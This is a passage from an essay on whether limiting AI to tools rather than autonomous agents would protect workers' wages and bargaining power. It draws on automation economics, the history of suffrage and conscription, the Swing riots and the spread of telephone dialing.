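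The premise about displaced workers looks the least certain. Drago and Laine, like Aguirre, cite Korinek's work on how automation could make wages collapse. But they also note a variant in which the share of tasks left to people drops sharply and then stops falling, so wages drop steeply and later recover. This variant may better match a world of tool AI, where people would always make some decisions. The recovery would restore most people's leverage only if most people could do the remaining tasks and employers needed large numbers of workers to do them. If a few thousand executives could make all the decisions, the recovery would mainly benefit those executives.

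### Automating a rare skill can open jobs to others

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) is the most direct reply to Brynjolfsson. It argues that AI researchers and policymakers should worry less about whether a machine automates a task and more about how workers fare, which depends mainly on whose task it is. If a machine takes over a rare skill, people without it may be able to enter the occupation.

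Their model has a product that requires two tasks. Only skilled workers can do the first one well, while anybody can do the second. Before AI, firms hire skilled workers to do both, because splitting a job between people wastes effort. Then AI becomes able to do the skilled task, and every worker can spend all day on the other one. After paying for the AI, the industry's income changes as follows:

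*Without AI: income = 1*

*With AI: income = 2α × (1 − β) × (1 − c)*

Here α is the total number of workers per skilled worker, β is the fraction of output lost by splitting the job, and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. The 2 appears because workers now spend twice as long on the task they still do.

Suppose there are three workers for each skilled one, splitting the job loses 40 percent of output, and the AI costs 30 percent of what it helps produce. Income is then 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 2.52. Firms in the model compete for workers, so workers can capture most of this income, up to 0.84 each. That is less than the maximum of 1 that a skilled worker could have earned before, but it may be much more than the others were earning elsewhere. The authors call this outcome a Turing transformation. If everyone already had the skill, α would be 1 and income would fall to 0.84, which is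 closer to Brynjolfsson's trap.

The paper's main real-world example is the navigation apps that made London cab drivers' knowledge obsolete. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but the apps also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and the paper puts the number of people driving for Uber at more than ten times that.

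This is a good answer to the claim that automation must reduce employment or workers' total pay, but it depends on people buying much more of the product. Output in the example rises from 1 to 3.6, and the model assumes that firms can sell all of it at the old price, which the insurer with 1,000 adjusters could not do.

The reply is also a weaker argument about leverage than about jobs. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's ability to threaten to use AI weakens skilled workers in pay negotiations, even where AI is too expensive to be worth using. Where firms do adopt it, new workers can enter because the job no longer requires a rare skill, which also makes each of them easy to replace. Uber's drivers could still cause a large loss by all refusing to work at once, but they would have to organize far more people than the old taxi drivers did.

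## The case that political voice rests on more than labor

A third position is that supporters of tool AI and their critics both overrate labor as a source of political power. On this view, rulers also share power because they fear revolt, are divided among themselves and need soldiers, and they find it hard to take power back later. Even if a strike by drivers no longer cost anyone much money, the drivers could still block the roads or vote for a party that promised to tax AI companies.

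Much of the evidence comes from how ordinary people got the vote. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, small elites in most Western countries let much larger groups vote, even though the elites could expect to pay higher taxes as a result. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes two broad types of explanation: elites share power to avoid something worse, such as a revolution, or because they want a public project that they can't pay for or carry out alone. An elite with very good AI tools would need fewer contributions from citizens but might have as much reason as ever to fear them.

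### A promise that elites could not take back

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden let poorer men vote mainly because of the threat of revolution. An elite could offer people money instead, but everybody knew it could stop paying once the threat passed. The vote solved this problem by letting the poor majority set taxes in quiet years too.

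A simplified version of their model shows when money is enough. Suppose a poor family earns 50 a year. It would have 70 in any year in which the rich paid as much tax as a government could collect from them. After a revolution, which destroys some of the country's wealth, it would have 60 every year. If the elite pays only when a revolution is possible, and this happens in a fraction q of all years, the family can expect:

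*average income = 50 + 20q*

If the threat appears one year in five, the average is 54. The family would do better by revolting, and only the vote, worth 70 every year, can prevent this. If the threat appears four years in five, the average is 66 and the payments are enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper, so readers should not rely too heavily on its exact threshold.

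Oddly, this implies that well-organized workers may be less likely to get political power, because the constant threat they pose makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck while a Prussian oligarchy continued to govern.

Their most detailed case is Britain. In 1831, after two decades of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform and told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The reform of 1867, which followed rioting in Hyde Park in 1866, increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. The timing fits the theory, but politicians who wanted reform had a motive to exaggerate the threat of revolution, and historians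 disagree about whether that threat was realistic.

The poor in this model threaten to take the elite's assets rather than to stop working. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines, there would be more to take, especially since machines are easier to seize than other people's skills. A fall in the value of labor would therefore make revolt more attractive, and concessions more likely, if nothing else changed.

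AI tools would probably change other conditions for a revolt. In the model, every attempted revolution succeeds, and people have no difficulty revolting together. AI tools could help a government find organizers early, which is separate from how many willing people it would need to put down a revolt. The owners might also be able to lock or disable their AI systems remotely, leaving revolutionaries with much less to seize.

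Jobs matter here too, though indirectly, because factories and unions made it easier for workers to organize. In Sweden, worker protests in November 1918 persuaded the Conservatives and the upper classes that they faced a revolutionary threat, and they accepted full democracy. Unemployed people can protest in equally large numbers, but they would have to build such organizations some other way.

### Why some elites wanted more voters

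Elites may also extend the vote without being forced to. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a larger electorate can give politicians better incentives, because buying votes with personal favors becomes too expensive.

Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, of whom 60 always support the same party. Politicians compete for the other 40. They can offer each of them £25 in favors, or they can build sewers worth £15 to every person in town. The favors are more effective, so the 60 loyal voters get nothing. Now the town doubles its electorate, and the same proportion of the new voters are undecided:

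| | 100 voters | 200 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided voters | 40 | 80 |
| Favors for each undecided voter | £25 | £12.50 |
| Value of sewers to each voter | £15 | £15 |
| Better way to win votes | Favors | Sewers |

The original 40 undecided voters lose by this, but the other 60 gain, so a majority of the old electorate would vote to enlarge it even if nobody threatened them.

British cities in the 1830s badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years. Diseases that started in poor districts spread to rich ones. Meanwhile, many town corporations spent their money on feasts and let land cheaply to their own members. Parliament gave more people the vote in national elections in 1832 and created elected town councils in 1835. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent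 in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads.

Lizzeri and Persico also quote figures that the reformer Lord John Russell presented to parliament in 1822. Among members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people, 19 out of 20 had voted for projects that Russell considered wasteful, compared with 47 out of 113 members for boroughs with more than 5,000 people. Russell was not a neutral judge of waste, but his use of these figures shows that at least one leading reformer thought a wider vote would improve government for people who could already vote.

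Poor relief fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, though one might expect it to have risen if fear of the poor had been the main motive. Parliament also made the bodies that controlled poor relief less democratic. Laws passed in 1818–19 and 1834 let wealthy property owners cast up to six votes each in these local decisions.

However, this does not refute Acemoglu and Robinson. The 1832 reform mostly helped the middle class and left the great majority of people without a vote, so it provides little evidence of what poor voters would have done. Lizzeri and Persico accept that government transfers rose after the 1890s and regard the two theories as complementary.

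If labor lost its value, rich people would still want protection from epidemics and corrupt officials, and some might support a broad electorate for that reason. But they would need only enough voters to make political favors too expensive, which could be far fewer than all citizens. The history of poor relief is also a bad sign, since Britain barred people who received public assistance from voting until 1917. If most citizens came to live on public payments, an elite with the same motives might let them vote on public services such as sewers but not on the payments themselves.

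### Protection for people who were getting rich

Both of these theories assume that the poor might claim the elite's money. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think that the elite usually took from others instead. An autocratic government could seize the property of anyone outside the ruling elite, so people getting rich from industry wanted political rights to protect themselves.

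In their model, a landed elite governs, a bourgeoisie earns much of the income from industry, and the masses are poor. The bourgeoisie rebels if:

*probability of winning × gain from sharing power > cost of rebelling*

As industry grows, the bourgeoisie has more income to protect and more money to fight with, so the left side of the inequality rises. An elite that sees this coming may share power to avoid a rebellion.

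Ansell and Samuels compare Britain in 1867 with China in 1880 using the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The index was 0.51 in Britain and 0.24 in China, where about 98 percent of the population were commoners, nearly all of them poor. Britain had a large new middle class that was growing richer relative to the poor, while China had no comparable group to challenge its rulers. The two countries differed in so many ways that this comparison proves little by itself, but *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* (Ansell and Samuels, 2015) reports a similar pattern in statistical tests. Autocracies with more unequal incomes were more likely to move toward democracy, and those with more unequal landholdings were less likely to.

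Rivalry of this kind could survive the loss of labor's value. Software billionaires, bankers, generals and officials might each fear that another group would capture the state, which could lead them to support independent courts and a strong legislature. It is less clear that anyone else would benefit. In the basic model, the masses are "politically inert", and the first concession gives power only to the bourgeoisie.

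Divided elites sometimes look for allies among ordinary people. Sweden's Liberals formed a coalition with the Social Democrats in 1917 and proposed votes for all men, but the Conservatives blocked the proposal until the unrest of the following year. The Social Democrats were useful allies partly because they could bring workers into the streets. People who could neither strike nor protest effectively would be less useful as allies.

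Inequality from AI might also resemble inequality in land more than inequality in Victorian industry. Land is scarce and can't be hidden from a tax collector, so landed elites had a lot to fear from democracy. If most income came from scarce data centers whose owners already controlled the government, there might be no rising group outside the elite.

### What conscripts could demand

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) starts from the premise that a government can force men into the army but can't easily force them to fight hard. A government that relies on conscripts therefore has to offer them something for their effort. It could promise money, but it would be tempted to break that promise once the war is over. The vote is a more credible offer because it gives former soldiers lasting control over taxes.

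A government could break a promise of votes too. In the model, it may keep its word because another war could come soon, and cheated citizens would not fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that democracy is most likely when the danger from abroad is moderate. When the danger is slight, the government offers nothing, and when it is very great, even a promise of money is believable because the government needs its soldiers' goodwill.

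Canada's example suggests that a state's need for soldiers can also win people the vote. In 1917, with conscription unpopular and soldiers badly needed, Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including female nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden all introduced universal suffrage in 1918 or 1919, but this is weaker evidence because Sweden did not fight in the First World War.

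Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, who describe the Canadian case, tested the theory on countries where some men still lacked the vote. Their data cover 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year) and 47 extensions of the vote. After adjusting for income, urbanization and several other factors, they estimated the chance of an extension in a given year:

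| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The difference between 2.3 and 1.5 percent could easily be due to chance. Conscription therefore seems to have mattered only when conscripts were risking their lives. It did not make extensions of the vote to women alone more likely, which fits the idea that the vote was a reward for fighting. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 47 extensions, but the result held up when Ingesson and colleagues looked at changes within each country.

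A soldier's vote did not always give him much power. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and broader moves to democracy. The new German Empire let all men over 25 vote in 1871, after the war with France, but landlords controlled the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers. Soldiers may have gained more financially. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, cited by Ingesson and colleagues, argue that governments sharply raised taxes on the rich in the 20th century to compensate those who fought in the two world wars.

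AI tools threaten military service least of all these sources of political voice, because so much of it has already gone. Ticchi and Vindigni's theory does not apply to professional armies, which Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Spain all now have. Better tools would make such countries even less likely to need millions of recruits again.

The history of women's suffrage shows how hard it is to separate military service from labor. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women won the vote partly by doing the factory jobs of men at the front. If so, their leverage came from their labor. Acemoglu and Robinson instead credit changed attitudes toward women in Britain, where the suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations but never seriously threatened revolution. If they are right, about half the adult population gained the vote without such a threat, and values can matter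 more than they do in most of these models.

### How long can institutions outlast their causes?

When France, Italy and Spain stopped relying on conscripts, their citizens kept the vote. This seems typical. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies without conscription were no more likely to break down or suffer coups than democracies with it. The need for soldiers may help explain why governments extended the vote, but governments did not withdraw it as soon as that need passed.

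Acemoglu and Robinson argue that once people have the vote and have formed political parties, it is relatively hard for any group to exclude the others. A would-be autocrat has to defeat organizations that already have members, money and seats in parliament, as well as any elites who fear they will be next. Their model goes further and assumes that nobody can ever take the vote away, which is too strong. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

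*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* replies that institutions that became powerful in industrial societies may work differently once ordinary people have lost most of their economic and military importance. The countries that ended conscription still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Nobody has yet observed a democracy that stopped needing its citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once. Rulers might not even have to abolish elections, since imperial Germany held them for decades without letting the winners govern.

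This is a good reason to doubt that institutions would last forever, but they may not need to. French democracy was two years old in 1850, and its parties had had little time to establish themselves. A century-old democracy would probably be harder to dismantle, and while it lasted, its citizens could vote for something that did not depend on their labor.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people who accepted a yearly payment from AI profits would be making the same mistake as a crowd that goes home with a temporary tax cut, because the payments could stop as soon as the people making them had nothing left to fear. A lasting share of control over the AI systems, or over the government that regulates them, would be harder to take back, but voters would have to get it while the elite still needed or feared them.

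## When replacing workers requires autonomy and when it does not

How long an elite needs ordinary people depends partly on whether replacing them requires an AI agent or only a good tool. Economic models of automation imply fairly clearly that a tool can replace most of the people in a single occupation, and that autonomy matters only for replacing the rest. It is less clear whether tools would be enough across a whole economy, because the work left to people can become very valuable.

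Most of these models divide production into tasks. For an insurer, the tasks might include reading a claim, estimating the damage and writing to the customer. The insurer gives each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes how new technology can both reduce and increase demand for labor. When a machine becomes cheaper at a task, it displaces the people who did it, and their earnings from that task go to the machine's owner. But production also becomes cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more people for its other tasks. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. In the paper's model, such tasks always raise both the demand for labor and labor's share of income. Labor fares worst under what the paper calls "so-so" automation, in which the machine is only slightly cheaper than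 the worker, because the worker loses the whole task and the saving is too small to create much demand for labor elsewhere.

In this model, the insurer compares only costs, so it doesn't matter whether the cheaper machine acts on its own or waits for instructions. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a paper on how automation would affect public finances in the European Union, uses an especially simple version. In its version, if machines of any kind take over another 5 percent of a sector's tasks, labor's share of the sector's income falls by 5 percentage points.

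### Ten times the output per worker

The effect on jobs is easiest to see in an industry where labor is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. Suppose a tool multiplies output per worker by *a* and wages stay the same.

1. Each unit of output now takes 1/*a* as much labor, so its price falls to 1/*a* of what it was.
2. Buyers respond according to the demand elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is constant, sales are *a*^*e* times as large as before.
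3. The number of workers the industry needs is its sales divided by output per worker, or *a*^*e* ÷ *a*.

This gives a short formula:

*employment after the tool ÷ employment before = a^(e − 1)*

For an industry with 1,000 workers and a tool that makes each of them ten times as productive, the results are:

| Demand elasticity | Sales, compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 100 |
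| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 316 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3,162 |

The insurer is in the first row because its number of claims is fixed. Healthcare and computer code belong in the last row if Autor's hopes for them are right. Whether employment rises or falls depends on whether the elasticity of demand is above or below one. A tool and an agent that each raised output per worker tenfold would have the same effect on employment.

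The formula overstates employment because it assumes that the tool is free. Suppose the supplier charges a tenth of the product's old price for every unit. Labor costs another tenth, so the price falls to a fifth of its old level instead of a tenth. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise to about 11 times their old level and employment would rise by 12 percent, whereas a free tool would have more than tripled employment. With an elasticity of one, half the workers would lose their jobs. The suppliers' power to raise prices, which worries Carvalho, is therefore a threat to jobs as well.

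Demand can also become less elastic as a price falls. People might buy much more software if its price halved, but a later tenfold cut may not lead them to buy ten times as much. Better tools could therefore help an occupation grow for years and then cause it to shrink, even if the tools became no more autonomous.

### The work that a tool leaves

With a tool, unlike an agent, people must do some of the work, and this limits how productive each of them can become. If people must still do 5 percent of the work, output per worker can rise at most 20-fold, even if the tool does the other 95 percent instantly. In general:

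*largest possible increase in output per worker = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people*

Much of the remaining work is directing the tool and checking what it did, so the limit rises with how much of the tool's work one person can supervise. The insurer's adjusters each settled ten claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 minutes. The table shows how many adjusters the insurer would need for the same 10,000 claims a day if they spent less time on each.

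| What the adjuster does | Minutes per claim | Share of the original work | Adjusters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the whole claim | 48 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Reads the file and approves the payment | 4.8 | 10% | 100 |
| Approves the payment from a summary | 2.4 | 5% | 50 |
| Approves from a summary, but only the one claim in ten that the software flags | 0.24 on average | 0.5% | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

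The software in the second and third rows is a tool by any definition that supporters of a ban use, since a person makes every decision. In the fourth row, it pays nine out of ten claims by itself, which makes it an agent or nearly one. Whether a ban would cover it depends on whether routine payments count as important decisions. But 950 of the 1,000 jobs are gone before the software reaches that stage. Full autonomy would remove the last five, which would gain the insurer little after cutting the other 995.

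Autonomy makes a much bigger difference where demand is elastic. With an elasticity of 1.5, an industry that started with 1,000 workers would employ about 4,500 if people had to do 5 percent of the work, and about 14,000 if they had to do half a percent. Each improvement in the tool would create jobs, because sales would grow faster than output per worker. But if people had to do none of the work, employment would drop to zero, however much sales grew.

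Amodei describes the history of farming similarly. Better plows made farmers more productive, and then threshing machines and seed drills took over entire tasks, which made the farmers' remaining work even more valuable. In his account, this can continue even when machines do 90 percent of the job. Farm employment fell steeply only once tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything. Amodei thinks the same pattern could hold for a factory machine that leaves people 1 percent of the work, such as loading it with raw material, because they could load 100 times as many machines.

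This leaves out demand. If farmers do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent of the work, they produce ten times as much food, but people don't eat ten times as much just because bread is cheaper. By the formula, farm employment starts to fall when demand grows more slowly than productivity, which can happen long before machines do nearly everything. Most farm jobs were lost to tools that still needed a human operator, such as the combine harvester.

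### What a ban would do to the price of AI

These calculations treat a ban as a limit on productivity. A ban could also affect how much workers have to pay for AI's help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) shows this by comparing an economy that has autonomous AI with one that has only AI advisers.

In the model, people spend their time on problems of varying difficulty and produce something only when they solve one. Those who know less become workers, and those who know more become solvers, who spend their time on the problems the workers cannot solve. Autonomous AI can do either job, but non-autonomous AI can only advise, so it produces nothing unless a person is working on the problem.

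Suppose AI can solve 85 percent of all problems, and one copy can advise two workers who know almost nothing themselves. With its advice, they each produce 0.85 units a day. An autonomous copy could produce 0.85 by working alone, so nobody will rent it out for less. The two workers together produce 1.70, pay 0.85 for the advice and keep 0.425 each. If the AI were prohibited from working alone, each worker would keep the full 0.85. This is because the model is built on the assumption that there is more computing power than people can use, so many copies would stand idle and competition would drive their price to zero.

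The ban doubles these workers' pay although the AI is no smarter and gives the same advice. In the bargaining formula, the ban removes the AI owner's outside option.

Ide and Talamàs find that non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, because they can use it for routine work and concentrate on the hardest problems. Autonomous AI that is only as good as an ordinary worker competes with the least knowledgeable people, and can therefore leave them worse off than they would be without AI. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because banning autonomy leaves some computing power unused.

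This result supports a ban better than Aguirre's argument that only agents could replace people wholesale, because it gives a reason tools would raise the pay of people with little knowledge. But it depends on AI being cheap. If a few suppliers could agree on a price, they would have no reason to let it fall to zero, and they would take the workers' gain.

The model also can't represent the tools that do the most damage at the insurer. In the model, an AI adviser makes a worker more likely to solve a problem, but the worker still has to spend the same time on it, so one worker can never do the work of ten. There are also always more problems to work on, so nobody is unemployed. The model probably describes tools that help people succeed more often, while the employment formula describes tools that let them finish sooner, and most useful AI tools do some of both.

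Higher pay does not give individual workers more leverage either. Everyone who relies on the free adviser earns the same 0.85, whatever they know, so an employer could replace any of them with any other. As a group, though, they would have leverage, because their part of the economy would produce nothing without them. With autonomous AI, by contrast, much of production would continue during a strike.

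### When scarce human work becomes valuable

The insurer's former adjusters can look for work in other industries, where their pay depends on how much those industries need the work people can still do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks left to people as a "weak link". For example, a house needs both a design and a roof. If AI makes designs almost free, builders make up a larger share of the cost of a house, and buyers bid up builders' pay.

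The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily buyers can replace one task with more of another. When σ is below one, tasks mostly complement each other, like the design and the roof. Korinek and colleagues assume a value of 0.5. They note that published estimates fall both above and below one, and that Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value in another 2026 paper.

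Their equation for how buyers divide their spending can show what happens to labor's share in a simplified economy where workers do some tasks and machines do all the others:

*labor's share = h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × c^(1 − σ))*

Here *h* is the share of tasks left to people, and *c* is what a machine charges for a task as a fraction of what a worker would charge. With σ at 0.5:

| Tasks left to people | Cost of a machine, compared with a worker | Labor's share of income |
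|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost the same | 50% |
| 50% | 1/100 | 91% |
| 1% | 1/100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1/100 | 1% |
| None | Any | 0% |

Workers who have lost half their tasks get a much larger share of income if machines are extremely cheap than if they are barely worth buying. But cheap machines can't make up for the loss of nearly all tasks. Whether labor's share recovers or tends to zero depends on whether machines get cheaper faster than they take over new tasks. It also depends on σ. If σ were 2 instead of 0.5, buyers would switch to whatever machines did cheaply, and workers with half the tasks would get 1 percent of income.

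Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In the row where people do 1 percent of the tasks, the same equations give an average wage about 84 times its level before automation, because total income is enormous even though labor's share of it is small. This assumes that investors can build as many machines as firms want. If machines could then also do the last 1 percent, no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the machine, and wages would fall back to roughly where they began. This resembles the collapse that Aguirre took from Korinek's earlier models.

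Amodei is skeptical of the argument that comparative advantage would protect workers even then. In principle, both sides can gain from trade when one is worse at everything. But he argues that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the small costs of dealing with them could outweigh any gain from the trade, and those who still had something to offer might earn very low wages.

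A ban on agents would leave some of these last tasks to people, and making the important decisions could become the weak link that keeps wages high.

However, the calculation assumes that any worker can do any remaining task. If only a few thousand people could make the decisions, they would collect the high wages and everyone else would have to compete with the machines.

The effect on leverage is also mixed. Because the tasks complement each other, a strike by every worker would stop production, even if people did only 1 percent of the tasks. But if only a tenth of workers went on strike, output would fall by about 9 percent when labor's share was 91 percent, and by only 1 percent when it was 9 percent. A well-paid workforce could therefore have very little leverage unless nearly all of it went on strike together.

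### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use a more detailed version of this model to work out how AI might affect the American economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Its parent company, Anthropic, sells AI models, so it has an interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, and perhaps also that the damage will be manageable. Two of the five authors, Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, are well-known economists of growth and AI, and the paper presents its conclusions as the authors' own. The authors used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant, and took some of their starting values from data on how people use it. Their equations and assumptions are public, so other economists can change the values and see how the results change.

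The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, which AI can affect. The rest, such as electricians, have jobs that AI doesn't affect directly. When people use AI for a task, it either augments a worker by making them more productive at that task or automates the task by doing it outright. Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups but have difficulty changing occupations.

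The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. They differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it improves productivity, and how far it displaces workers:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of work done with AI or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
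| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls by about 15 percentage points, nearly all of it in three and a half years. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* puts past falls at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Workers as a whole would earn almost exactly what they would without AI, and all of the increase in GDP would go to the owners of capital.

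This would weaken workers' leverage but not come close to eliminating it. If a tenth of all workers walked out, the immediate loss would be about 4.5 percent of output instead of 6 percent. Leverage would also shift from workers in cognitive jobs to those in all other jobs. Wages in cognitive jobs would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and more than a fifth of those jobs would disappear. Wages in all other jobs would be about 34 percent higher, because the supply of workers such as builders and electricians would limit output. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could weaken these workers' position too, and the analysis stops at 2030 largely for this reason.

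The rise in average wages in all three scenarios depends partly on the assumption that investors can quickly supply more machines and computing power. If investors were slower, owners of the existing machines could charge more for them. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI if the supply of capital were much less responsive, and 30 percent higher if it were unlimited.

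Autonomy enters the model through the share of AI use that automates. Korinek and colleagues write that 50 percent describes how people use chatbots today, and 90 percent describes a world where agents are the norm. Their equations make it possible to change this assumption and keep the rest of the extreme scenario. Ignoring the time that displaced workers need to find new jobs, the results are roughly:

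| Share of AI use that automates | New human tasks per automated task | Labor's share of income in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 51% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0% | No tasks automated | 59% |

The results depend heavily on automation. If AI only augmented workers, labor would lose about one percentage point of income instead of 15. Better tools would still push about 7 percent of cognitive workers into other occupations, compared with about 23 percent in the extreme case. This is because, as in the employment formula, people buy more of a task when AI makes it cheaper, but with an elasticity of 0.5 they don't buy enough more to keep everyone busy.

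But automation in this model is much broader than agency. In the data it relies on, a use of Claude counts as automation when someone delegates a piece of work and Claude carries it out. About half of the conversations on Claude's website fit this definition, as does about three quarters of the use by programs that connect to Claude directly. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract, then reads and signs it, has automated the drafting with a tool. A ban on agents might therefore leave half or more of AI use as automation, and labor's share could still fall to about 51 percent.

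The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Suppose instead that it created one for every two it automated, close to the ratio Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1987 to 2017. That would protect labor's share more than cutting automation from 90 to 50 percent. A ban on agents would not directly create new tasks, but it would keep machines from taking over any decisions and approvals those tasks involved.

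## What earlier machines did to workers and their bargaining power

Threshing machines, telephone dials and cash machines had no goals and made no decisions. Their history can therefore show whether a machine needs autonomy to displace workers or weaken their bargaining power. Economists have measured the effects on jobs quite well. There is less direct evidence on bargaining power, and some of the effect has to be inferred from what a strike could still have stopped once the machine was running.

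### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers in early 19th-century England spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain to loosen it from the husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A worker could thresh about five times as much grain with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Women and boys could help run the machine, so farmers needed fewer men to thresh by hand.

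The "Captain Swing" riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties over the next two years, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

The poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, rather than the machines, may have caused the riots. To test this, *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, then compared their locations with those of the riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

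This comparison could still mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had no more unrest than others before 1830, but they acquired more machines and then had more riots. By this method, each recorded machine led to more than six additional riots, up from about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally because most machines never appeared in an advertisement, so each recorded one probably stands for several. But by both methods, more machines led to more riots.

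Many of the displaced men had no other winter work. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. Their own summary statistics give a winter average of 12.8 percent, so these figures are probably the increase from summer to winter. The machines had no effect on summer unemployment. They raised landowners' profits and reduced labor's share of income.

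A farm laborer with a flail could once have threatened to leave his employer's grain unthreshed. After the farmer bought a machine, that threat was much weaker, and laborers turned to arson and machine-breaking, which gave them some power. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men to employ that he set them to dig with spades instead of using a plow. An earlier working paper with the same title as their published article, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterward, and that patenting slowed too. These findings deserve less weight because the article does not repeat them.

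The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the political reforms that followed. If that is right, displaced workers helped win the Reform Act of 1832, which mostly gave the vote to richer people.

In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth think this is because laborers near these centers could move to a town and find work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the soil method was too imprecise to use on parts of the sample. But they fit the wage formula, in which a worker with a good outside option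 loses less when a machine arrives.

### Dialing without an operator

In 1910, most telephone calls needed an operator to connect two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Because many women did the work for only a few years, as many as 15 percent of those born around 1900 may have done it at some point. Their main employer, AT&T, was the largest employer in the United States.

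AT&T then began to install mechanical switches and give its customers telephones with dials. The system was about as pure a tool as one could design, because the caller chose and dialed the number and the machine made the connection.

Dial service reached similar cities at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got it in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences to compare 261 cities that switched to dial by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, all with at most 100,000 people in 1920. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as telephone operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 percent.

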